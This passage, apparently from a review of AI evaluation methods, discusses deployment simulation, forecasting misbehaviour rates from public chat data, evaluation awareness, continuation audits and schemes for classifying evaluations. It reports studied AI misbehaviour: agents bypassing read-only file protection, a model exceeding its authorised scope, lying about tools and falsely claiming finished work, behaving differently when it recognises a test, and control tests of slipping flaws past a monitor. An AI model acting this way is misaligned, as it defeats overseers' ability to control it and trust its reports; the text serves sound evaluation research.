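Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the additional resources and 49.5% of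 the time when the simulating model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that a GPT-5.4-based judge couldn't tell the endings apart, and the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against that kind of judge. Comparing how much misbehaviour occurs in simulated and real sessions is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 replaced itself in the simulation, its rate of misbehaviour was similar to that in real use. OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

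### How rare a behaviour the sample can show

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger the random sample an evaluator needs to expect to see it. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies. The chance that a sample of 100,000 replies contains no cases is 0.99997 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.05, so the evaluator has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, as Sheahan and Carroll calculate. In general, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* replies for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with rate *p*.

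Measuring a rate takes more data than finding one case. If the evaluator finds exactly three cases in 100,000 replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies will also add about ten false alarms to the three genuine cases, so somebody has to check the flagged replies.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure might occur once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would then have about a 10% chance of including it, and the evaluators would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance.

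As a possible remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often in future versions and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if evaluators include conversations about weapons at 50 times their normal frequency, they can count each failure among them as one fiftieth of a case. This only works if evaluators can guess which conversations are risky, and it can't reveal dangers that depend on new tools unavailable in the old conversations.

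### Forecasts from WildChat

Outside researchers can't normally see ChatGPT traffic, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, instead. OpenAI had recent models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production data. With WildChat, most categories had average errors within a factor of about three, which is surprisingly good given that people held those conversations with much older models. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in actual use, although the models in the original conversations did not show this behavior.

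Individual forecasts varied widely around these averages. In an analysis that also included GPT-5 and the older model o3, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders could use forecasts this accurate to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a small improvement between releases.

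Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, than for the other categories. But they also give an average error of only 3.6× for all the misalignment categories, most of which are among these six. They must have calculated the two figures differently, so the exact ratio is hard to interpret.

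Outside evaluators also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, because it is hard to show that a model hid its doubts without knowing that it had any.

Researchers can give the same public conversations to models from any company, as Sheahan and Carroll did to rank 15 models for their comparison with Petri. But researchers have validated the forecasts only for OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations are with earlier ChatGPT models, so they may represent OpenAI's users better than other companies' users.

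### Evaluation awareness and the source of the data

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects this, the results will be too favourable.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, which shows how recognisable the tests are. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test.

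| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. The classifier labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

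The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The near-100% figures don't mean that all traditional evaluations are misleading, because a model that recognises a mathematics exam may still answer it the same way. Recognition is a bigger problem in alignment tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it treats its actions as real.

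*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model can tell that it is being tested. It distinguishes clues in the environment, such as implausible tool responses, from clues in the task, such as an unusually dangerous assignment. The researchers had a model summarise the tasks in logs of UK AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment based on Petri, so that the kind of task stayed constant while the environment changed.

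Most of the models couldn't reliably tell these simulations from the real sessions, and the best of them chose correctly 62% of the time. But when the researchers used the same environment for scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could recognise the tests. The high stakes often came up in their reasoning. More realistic tools and users won't remove that clue, because people rarely give models assignments with such high stakes in ordinary use.

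Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide. This argument assumes that someone will eventually give the model such tasks in real use, and that the model won't then find other evidence that the situation is real.

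A low rate of stated awareness can also be misleading, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra stated that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before release, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

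### The case for designed and synthetic data

Designed tests are most useful for dangers that rarely or never occur in real traffic. Few ChatGPT users ask for help with a biological weapon, and those who do may be less skilled than the attackers a government worries about. A suitable conversation may not appear for years, but a specialist can write 100 test questions in a few weeks.

Designed data also let the tester change one factor while keeping the rest fixed. Souly and colleagues built their sabotage scenarios from four factors: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Changing the purpose of the research had a large effect on the refusals, but removing the threat of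 replacement made no overall difference. In real traffic these factors vary together, so the cause would have been much harder to find.

Privacy is another reason to use invented data. A laboratory can publish an invented medical conversation with its marking scheme so that other people can repeat the test. It can't publish a patient's real conversation unless the patient agrees, and removing names may not hide the patient's identity if the details are unusual. OpenAI publishes only overall rates and statistical comparisons from its private traffic, so outsiders have to trust its sampling and grading.

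Designed tests don't need an earlier deployment either. A company releasing its first model has no traffic to replay, and an established company has none for a new kind of product. For example, someone simulating the first AI agent with access to bank accounts could only use conversations in which no agent had that access.

The usual objections to scenarios written by evaluators are that evaluators can test only for what they have imagined, and that their scenarios make failures look more or less common than they are. These are good reasons not to read the results as failure rates in ordinary use, but they don't weaken a finding that a model can be made to do something dangerous.

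### Limits of real traffic

"Real traffic" usually means the traffic that a company is allowed to use and its software can process. OpenAI's main study covered only users who allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, developers using the API, Codex sessions and conversations with attached files. A company choosing a model to analyse its contracts would therefore learn little about its own use from these rates.

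People who opt out may also behave differently from those who don't. For example, they may be more likely to discuss illness or legal problems, and the sample would then underrepresent conversations where bad advice does the most harm. A larger sample of the remaining users wouldn't correct this.

Stored conversations reflect old habits too. People adjusted their requests to what the previous model could do, and they will adjust again when a new model can do more. School terms, news events and new tools can also change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI had changed instructions and other settings during those weeks, so shifts in what people asked may explain only part of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations,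 even though a longer period would cover more kinds of use.

The prefixes also contain replies by the old model. A candidate model might detect that it did not write the earlier replies, and a chat that went badly with the old model might never have reached the same point with the new one. The error from using old conversations was fairly modest for the GPT-5 models, which resemble one another, but it could be much larger for a model with very different abilities.

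### Who can check the results

OpenAI developed the models, chose the categories, wrote the graders and ran the comparison with real use, and only OpenAI can see the conversations. But registering the forecasts limited the company's freedom to adjust them after seeing the results, and the researchers disclosed a correction that counted against their method.

Using the same graders before and after release can also hide the graders' errors. If they miss half of all lies about tools, both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates. The comparison therefore tests how well the simulation predicts the graders' later verdicts, and somebody has to check separately whether those verdicts are right. OpenAI reused graders that it had validated for earlier safety documents, and it acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

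No independent group appears to have repeated the forecasts. Outsiders could make their own forecasts from WildChat, but they would need a company's production rates to check them. Another large developer could repeat the whole study on its own traffic, and an auditor with access to the conversations could regrade a random sample.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is the closest independent work. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public dataset, and cut each one partway through. A model then continued the session for up to three exchanges, writing both the user's messages and the tools' responses. It steered the conversation towards one of three situations in which an agent might exceed its instructions, such as finding a colleague's login details. Testing three models in all three situations produced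 900 audits.

The continuations seemed about as realistic as the originals. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the original sessions as more realistic 43% of the time, the continuations 42%, and scenarios that a model had written from scratch 29%. The comparison of continuations with originals used only ten sessions. A scan of the 900 audits found five in which the model under test voiced some suspicion that it was being tested, and none in which it said so outright. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

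These results, from different data and several companies' models, support OpenAI's claim that real conversations make tests harder to recognise, but they don't test OpenAI's forecasts. When an agent had to edit a read-only file, the three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a written rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. The researchers arranged this situation, and nobody knows how often it arises in real work.

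The judge in the study came from the same model family as one of the models tested, which may have affected that model's results. A person checked the judge's verdicts on 30 audits. For two of the situations, they agreed with the judge in every case they could decide, but for the third they agreed in only seven of ten. All three disagreements were about edits to comments or documents, which the written rules counted as misbehaviour and the person did not.

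A continuation audit combines real and synthetic data, so neither label describes it well. Users and an earlier agent produced the opening, a model wrote the rest of the user's messages, and the tools were simulated throughout the continuation. The researchers balanced the sample across software projects, then had a model choose the point in each session that best suited the planned situation. Recording the data source only as "real coding sessions" could easily lead someone to mistake the 87 to 94% for a rate of misconduct among programmers' agents.

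## Whether the four dimensions are independent and sufficient

The four dimensions are independent if an evaluation's value on one doesn't determine its values on the others. They are sufficient if evaluations with the same four values support the same kind of conclusion. The easiest way to check both is to classify some real evaluations on all four dimensions, including two built in ways the earlier examples don't cover.

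### Tests built from companies' own work

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from work that seven companies want AI agents to do. The researchers spent about a month with each company because the first description of a job usually left out most of it. One company asked for help converting Word documents into a data format, and the researchers learned in meetings that the job involved four stages of reasoning about the rules of a clinical trial. They then picked a part of each job that could stand alone, wrote it up in a standard form and ran it in a sealed environment. In one task, the agent chooses six candidates from 24 job applications, and its score depends on whom the company chose to interview.

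They tested 14 pairings of six models with four agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, the best result, but only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged many of the answers, which may have favoured it over other companies' models, but that bias can't easily explain a gap between two products running the same model.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests new versions of an agent that helps customers with their cards. A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent. When the agent calls a tool that could change an account, the simulator makes up the result, so the tests never change a real account.

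To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions that Nubank had already deployed. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 high, but with only four versions, a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote too much. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in 22% of simulated ones.

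Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor agent. In simulation, its fifth version passed customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first. Nubank later compared the new agent with the old one in a live A/B test. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent, and a customer satisfaction score was 36.69 points higher.

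This is a good result for the agent but only an indirect test of the simulator. The live test compared the new agent with the older one, which handled fewer kinds of request, not with the new agent's first version. Only versions that pass the simulation are tested live, so the results also can't show how many good versions the simulation rejected.

The table below also includes the Petri audits from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Two auditing models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each turned 181 short instructions into conversations with the model under test. Three models, including GPT-5.1, then scored the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the mix of instructions is largely arbitrary.

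### Ten evaluations coded

The table allows only a few values for each dimension. The object is a model, a system (including applications) or people using AI. Timing is before or after people outside the developer start using the tested version. The constructs are capability, propensity, safeguard strength and effect on people, which covers uplift and wider impacts. The table omits robustness and fairness to keep the list of constructs short. The sources are live use, stored traffic, designed tasks and generated data. Where two careful coders could disagree, the cell gives both values, with the more plausible one first.

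| Evaluation | Object | Timing | Construct | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 run on GPT-6 Astra | Model or system | Before | Capability | Designed |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Model or system | Before | Capability or propensity | Designed |
| Laboratory trial with novices | People | After or before | Effect on people | Designed or live use |
| Jailbreak test of GPT-5.4 | Model | Before | Safeguard strength | Designed or generated |
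| Deployment simulation for GPT-5.4 | System or model | Before or after | Propensity | Stored traffic |
| Petri 2.0 audits | Model or system | After | Propensity | Generated or designed |
| AlphaEval | System | After | Capability | Designed or stored traffic |
| Nubank's simulated screening | System | Before or after | Capability or propensity | Generated or stored traffic |
| Nubank's live A/B test | People or system | After or before | Effect on people or capability | Live use |
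| Review of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 | System or model | After | Propensity | Live use or stored traffic |

Coders could disagree about 19 of the 40 cells, and every row has at least one.

Six of these cells concern the object. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models, but a model in any harness is a system. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the time horizon by the tasks that "AI models" complete, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by what an "AI agent" can do, and an agent includes software around the model. In the deployment simulation and the ChatGPT review, graders labelled a model's reply, but the model wrote it inside a product or a copy of one. Petri's auditor can write the model's standing instructions and invent tools for it, so each conversation arguably tests a small made-up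 system. In its A/B test, Nubank changed only the agent but measured what customers did and how they felt.

Timing is unclear in four cases. The models in the laboratory trial were on sale, but Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, so the versions they tested may not have been the ones customers could get. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release and its final ones afterwards. Nubank simulated both deployed versions and unreleased candidates. Its A/B test involved real customers, but most customers in Brazil got the agent only after the test.

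Three constructs are open to dispute. METR's result depends on how it scores cheating. An agent that passes customers to human staff unnecessarily may be unable to help them, or may give up too soon. In the A/B test, the share of customers who finish without human help looks like a measure of capability, while satisfaction is an effect on people.

The other six disagreements are about the source. In the laboratory trial, the researchers set the tasks but the participants wrote the prompts. The jailbreak test took its scenarios from red-teaming exercises, but the attacker adapts its messages, and a coder could count those as generated. Petri uses designed instructions and generated conversations. AlphaEval's job applications are close to stored traffic, while other AlphaEval tasks are heavily reworked. A model wrote all of Nubank's simulated messages, but the researchers had used real conversations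 to set up the simulator. The replies in the ChatGPT review came from live use, but the graders read them later from storage.

Coding rules would settle many of these cases. For example, a coder could take the object from the evaluator's main claim, then date the test by that object's release. Splitting the row would settle others, such as Nubank's deployed and candidate versions. AlphaEval is harder to classify because the source differs from task to task and the overall score combines the tasks.

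### The missing combinations

Three objects, two timings, four constructs and four sources give 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations. If we use the first value in each disputed cell, the ten evaluations fill nine combinations, because the ARC-AGI-3 and METR tests have the same codes. The other 87 are empty for different reasons.

| Missing combinations | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people, with a model or system as the object | 16 | Impossible |
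| Claims about a model based on live use | 6 | Unusual |
| People working from stored traffic | 8 | Unusual |
| Other tests of people using AI | 22 | Mostly neglected |
| Other tests of models and systems | 35 | Mostly absent because the table is small |

All 16 impossible combinations pair an effect on people with an object other than people. A claim about such an effect is necessarily about people, so choosing that construct determines the object. The construct and object dimensions are therefore not fully independent.

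The number of impossible combinations also depends on what "before" means. If it means before release, a developer can still study live use, because employees often use a system before outsiders do. But if it means before NIST's "at least partial working operation", live use is impossible by definition, which rules out another ten combinations, for a total of 26.

Under either definition, an evaluation can use stored traffic before the model's release. The traffic must come from an earlier deployment, but that deployment can be of a different model, as in deployment simulation.

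Claims about a model are rarely based on live use, because users reach the model through a product and its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the product. Nubank came close to isolating the model's effect in a second A/B test, when it replaced its agent's model with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. But the engineers had also adjusted the instructions to suit the new model, so the result can't be attributed to the model alone. Few tests of people use stored traffic, because participants would have to take over a stranger's conversation halfway through.

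The combinations involving people are the best candidates for new work. People using AI account for 32 of the 80 possible combinations but only two of the nine filled in the table. That could be an accident of the selection, but Burden and colleagues found a similar gap, with only four papers in their survey (3.2%) measuring real-world impact. They blame the ethical and practical difficulties of experiments on people, and the slow pace of such research relative to AI.

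A useful test that is still missing would measure safeguard strength with people as the object. The laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so it can't show whether they would have stopped a novice. A new trial could give one group the internet alone, another a protected model and a third an unprotected model. If the unprotected model helped people and the protected one did not, that would be much better evidence that the safeguards work than a count of refusals.

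Most of the 35 remaining combinations are ordinary. The ranking of 15 models on WildChat prompts is an example of one, because it measured the propensities of released models on stored traffic.

Dimensions can also be correlated even when every combination is possible. Evaluations of live use nearly always test systems or the people using them. The date of an evaluation is less strongly correlated with what it tests, because anyone with access can run a benchmark or an audit on a model after its release, as Anthropic did with Petri.

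### The same four codes, different conclusions

Suppose two teams test the safeguards of the same unreleased model. The first team gives it 1,000 harmful requests that specialists wrote in advance, and an automatic grader finds that it refuses 990. On the second team, five experts spend a week trying to get the model to give instructions for making a weapon, and one finds a wording that works every time. Both evaluations get the codes "model", "before", "safeguard strength" and "designed".

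The benchmark shows a 1% failure rate on that list, which the developer can compare with another model's. The red-teaming exercise shows that a skilled person can defeat the safeguards completely, but the success of one expert in five is not an estimate of how many attackers would manage it.

According to Burden and colleagues' survey, benchmarks usually have a fixed procedure, objective answers and average scores, while red-teamers work interactively, use subjective judgement and search for the worst case. The best way to find out which of these differences matters is to change them one at a time.

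The judge doesn't explain the difference, because the result would still be a failure rate if experts graded the 1,000 replies by hand. Adversarial intent doesn't explain it either, because a list of only known jailbreaks would also give a failure rate, just for harder requests. An outside team might be more credible than the developer's own, but it would report the same kind of finding. Access to the model's private reasoning might help the experts find the weakness sooner, but they would find the same weakness.

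Changing the procedure does make the difference disappear. If the experts had to submit all their attacks before seeing any replies, they would just be writing another fixed list. They can find the worst case because they use each reply to choose the next attack. A tester can also report the worst result from a fixed list, but the list includes only attacks that someone thought of in advance. Procedure, with the values "fixed" and "adaptive", is therefore the strongest candidate for a fifth dimension.

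### Values that are too broad

Other pairs with identical codes need finer values within the existing dimensions rather than a new dimension. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, as the laboratory trial did. Both studies would get the codes "people", "after", "effect on people" and "designed". But participants in the 2026 study answered questions and wrote code, while those in the laboratory trial handled samples. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in the 2026 study, but the laboratory trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks.

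The results are compatible. In the laboratory, the group with AI access was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, though most participants in both groups did not finish the whole sequence. Models may be better at helping a novice with the next step than at helping them complete weeks of practical work. "Uplift" covers both kinds of help, so a coder also needs to record what participants were trying to do.

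The "stored traffic" value is also too broad. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations draw on production traffic, as deployment simulation does. Challenging Prompts and the simulation are therefore assigned the same source, although OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them. Williams and colleagues could read a forecast directly from the simulation, but to get one from Challenging Prompts they first had to fit a statistical relationship between past scores and past production rates. Recording how the evaluator selected the inputs would distinguish the two evaluations.

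### The cost of more detail

Adding procedure as a fifth dimension with two values would double the 96 combinations to 192. Adding the judge, adversarial intent, the evaluator and access, also with two values each, would raise the total to 3,072, and nearly all of those combinations would be empty. Coders would also agree less often. If two coders agree on each dimension 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will give an evaluation identical codes about 66% of the time with four dimensions, 59% with five and 39% with all nine.

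Even procedure is sometimes hard to code. Burden and colleagues call a test fixed if its starting inputs are fixed, regardless of how the interaction develops. Petri is fixed by that definition because it starts from a fixed set of instructions. But Petri's auditor can also roll a conversation back and try something else, according to Anthropic, and that is much closer to what a red-teamer does.

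Realism is another possible dimension, but it would be harder still to code, and its effect on results seems uneven. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave an automated auditor ready-made materials so that it did not have to invent a codebase. According to Anthropic, its audits then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for misbehaviour had become less obvious and some models missed them.

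Access and the evaluator's independence are better recorded as notes than as codes, because a code such as "external evaluator" or "deep access" leaves out too much. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

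A note should also list which safeguards were active. OpenAI reports that, in a test of whether models stay within their authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol was running without its production safeguards, so the 48% is weak evidence of how often it would do so with them on.

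## The published classifications compared

Seven published schemes for classifying AI evaluations share many terms but few definitions, mainly because their designers had different aims. Xia and colleagues wanted AI researchers, software engineers and people who work in governance to understand one another. AI researchers, for example, use "validation" to mean checking a model's results on a particular set of data, but in the common vocabulary that Xia and colleagues propose, it means confirming that a model or system serves its users' purposes. The Frontier Model Forum wanted shared terms for safety tests done before release, and it has a separate scheme that covers only biological risks.

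Carro and colleagues designed a framework for analysing tests of capability. Bordes and colleagues at Meta wrote Eval Factsheets, a questionnaire for documenting any evaluation. Grey and Segerie (2025) wrote *Safety by Measurement*, a review of safety evaluations, for the AI Safety Atlas textbook. Burden and colleagues tried to map how different research communities evaluate AI.

| Scheme | Main divisions | Basis |
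|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Component or system; narrow or general AI; quality and risk, accuracy, capability | Definitions from several fields |
| Frontier Model Forum, general | Method; objective | Public literature and experts from member companies |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology | Method; domain | Experts inside and outside the member companies |
| Burden and colleagues | 11 dimensions of goals, methods and culture; six paradigms | More than 125 labelled papers |
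| Carro and colleagues | Seven elements of an evaluation, with 17 parts | The designs of "numerous" evaluations |
| Grey and Segerie | Property; technique; governance framework | A literature review |
| Bordes and colleagues | Context, scope, structure, method, alignment; 27 questions | "Hundreds" of evaluations |

Some of these schemes sort evaluations into classes, while others are more like forms to fill in. The Frontier Model Forum's general scheme gives an evaluation a short label, such as "red-teaming exercise, safeguard evaluation", whereas Carro and colleagues' framework or a factsheet gives a page of details. Those details help a reader judge or repeat a single evaluation, but the reader still has to decide which details two evaluations must share to count as the same kind.

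None of the seven classifications sorts tests by subject matter alone. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, has drafted a scheme that does, and it lists the HellaSwag benchmark under commonsense reasoning, logical deduction and story generation.

### How Burden and colleagues mapped the field

Burden and colleagues labelled each paper in their survey on 11 dimensions. Three concern goals: the property of interest (such as performance, safety or cost), how the evaluators summarised their results, and whether they tested a system, a component or an algorithm. Five concern methods: whether the evaluators reported a score or inferred a construct, where the tasks came from, how the procedure unfolded, what the evaluators compared the answers with, and whether the system picked or produced its answers. The other three concern culture: who ran the evaluation, why, and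 in which discipline.

Burden and colleagues took the unusual step of recording culture because they think researchers from different disciplines often work in isolation and overlook one another's results. They define a paradigm as a group of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions, and they found six.

| Paradigm | Papers | Share | Usual aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | Compare systems under constant conditions | ImageNet, a test of image recognition |
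| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | A study of whether models that learn "A is B" also learn "B is A" |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | 12% | Measure an underlying trait | A study that infers mathematical ability with methods from psychological testing |
| Evals | 13 | 10% | Find unsafe behaviour | Red teaming of language models |
| TEVV | 10 | 7.9% | Guarantee or bound behaviour | Safety methods for systems that learn by trial and error |
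| Real-world impact | 4 | 3.2% | Measure what AI changes for people | A study of how helpful models are to people doing mathematics |

The paradigms differ more in how researchers use a test than in the test itself. Suppose three researchers have the same 100 addition problems. The benchmarking researcher gives them to ten models and ranks the models by score. The exploratory researcher suspects that models lose track of carried digits, so she compares results on problems with and without carrying. The construct-oriented researcher fits a curve relating each problem's difficulty to a model's chance of solving it, and uses the curve to estimate the model's arithmetic ability. A classification of datasets would not distinguish these three uses.

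Burden and colleagues call one paradigm "Evals". It covers work on safety, usually with tasks designed to provoke failures and results that a person has to judge. The name is confusing because many people use the word for evaluations of any kind.

### What the clusters show

To draw their map, Burden and colleagues calculated the Jaccard distance between each pair of papers, which is the share of their combined labels that the two papers don't have in common. If two papers each have one label on each of the 11 dimensions and share eight of them, they have 14 different labels between them, and the distance is 1 − 8/14, or about 0.43. If they share only two, they have 20 different labels, and the distance is 0.9. Burden and colleagues then arranged the papers on a flat map using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar items close together. They coloured each point by paradigm and found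 clusters that matched the colours.

The clusters are good evidence that the labels tend to occur together, since there would be few clusters if the 11 dimensions were independent. In the Evals papers, for example, a person usually steers the test, judges the answers subjectively and looks for the worst case. A paradigm is a set of choices that researchers habitually make together, so some combinations may be rare only because few people have tried them.

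The map is much weaker evidence that there are exactly six paradigms. Burden and colleagues assigned the papers to paradigms themselves and used the same labels to describe what sets the paradigms apart. A match between colours and clusters therefore partly shows that the researchers were consistent. UMAP can also make the gaps between groups look wider than they are. A stronger test would be to have other people label new papers without knowing the paradigms, then check whether the same six groups appeared.

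The distance also weights all labels equally. Whether a system picks or produces its answers counts as much as whether the researchers wanted to compare systems or guarantee safety, although Burden and colleagues found that the first distinction did not help tell paradigms apart. Giving more weight to purpose might produce a different map from the same labels.

Only about six papers belong to a second paradigm, since the shares imply a sample of about 126 papers and the counts add up to 132. One of these papers describes tests that language models wrote. It fits benchmarking because it produced a large standard set of questions, but its aim of assuring safety is typical of Evals. CogBench, which gives language models experiments from psychology, is both construct-oriented and exploratory.

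### How far the shares can be trusted

Burden and colleagues chose papers to represent the variety of approaches, mostly from the previous five years, and added older works that people still use. Because this was not a random sample, the table's 57% figure for benchmarking is not an estimate of its share of all AI evaluation.

They warn that their selection may be biased, and that benchmarking may be over-represented because of the current focus on language models. They tried to reduce the bias by looking for works that differed from one another. This probably helped them find rare approaches, but it also left out many works that use the most common ones. The true share of benchmarking could therefore be higher or lower than 57%.

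The figure for real-world impact is especially sensitive to which papers the researchers happened to find. Four more such papers would have raised it from 3.2% to about 6.2%. The exact percentage therefore means little, but such studies are probably still uncommon, since researchers who were looking for variety found only four.

The labels are uncertain too. Burden and colleagues accept that raters may disagree about borderline labels, and therefore about a paper's paradigm, but they don't report how much their raters agreed. If agreement was as modest as in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, different raters could put quite a few papers near the edges of the clusters in another paradigm.

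Their survey has gaps that a larger sample wouldn't fill. It leaves out purely theoretical proposals and methods for making existing tests cheaper. It has no dimension for the ethics of how an evaluation was created, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, because few papers report this. It also has no dimension for when an evaluation takes place. A label for tasks performed in "operation" comes close, but it would also apply to an uplift study of an unreleased model.

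### Three meanings of testing a safeguard

Several of the schemes include tests of protective measures but define them differently. The Frontier Model Forum's safeguard evaluations focus mostly on people who try to misuse the model.

Grey and Segerie include control as a category alongside capability and propensity. A control evaluation checks whether protective measures hold when the AI itself tries to get around them. They explicitly exclude attacks by humans, which they treat as misuse.

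Xia and colleagues propose judging what they call "guardrails" on four attributes: whether they work across different systems, whether developers can adapt them, whether users can understand them, and whether they comply with standards. They exclude how effective the guardrails are in a particular system.

Suppose a company has a filter on its chatbot and a program that reviews code written by its AI agent. A safeguard evaluation would test whether a customer can trick the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. A control evaluation would test whether the agent can slip a hidden flaw past the reviewing program. A guardrail evaluation, in Xia and colleagues' sense, would test whether the company could adapt the filter to another country's laws. The company could do well on any one of these and badly on the others, so if it reports only that it has "evaluated its safeguards", readers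 can't tell which of them it ran.

The meaning of "safeguard evaluation" varies even within one organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's general scheme lists it as one of three objectives, and an evaluator can pursue it by benchmark or by red teaming. The Forum's biology scheme lists safeguard evaluations as one kind of benchmark, but also uses the term as an extra label for tests in any domain.

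Grey and Segerie acknowledge that their three categories overlap and say they separate them for clarity. Their example is truthfulness, which requires both knowing the truth and being willing to tell it, so a model that becomes more truthful may only have learned more facts. Control overlaps with the other two categories because testers are supposed to bring out the model's best abilities and worst tendencies at the same time.

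They also point out that a system can pass a control evaluation for different reasons. A physical barrier may stop the model, a monitor may catch it, or the model may lack the skill to succeed. If lack of skill is the reason, the result may not hold for the next model, so evaluators should record why an attack failed.

Some evaluations don't fit particular schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's three general objectives are maximal capability, safeguards and uplift. None of them covers deployment simulation, which measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, although the Forum leaves room for other objectives by saying only that safety evaluations "may include" these three. Deployment simulation fits naturally under propensity in Grey and Segerie's scheme, but uplift has no natural place there, because their three properties all belong to the AI and its safeguards, while uplift is a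 change in what people can do. Carro and colleagues deliberately exclude studies of real-world impact.

### One simulated attack under seven schemes

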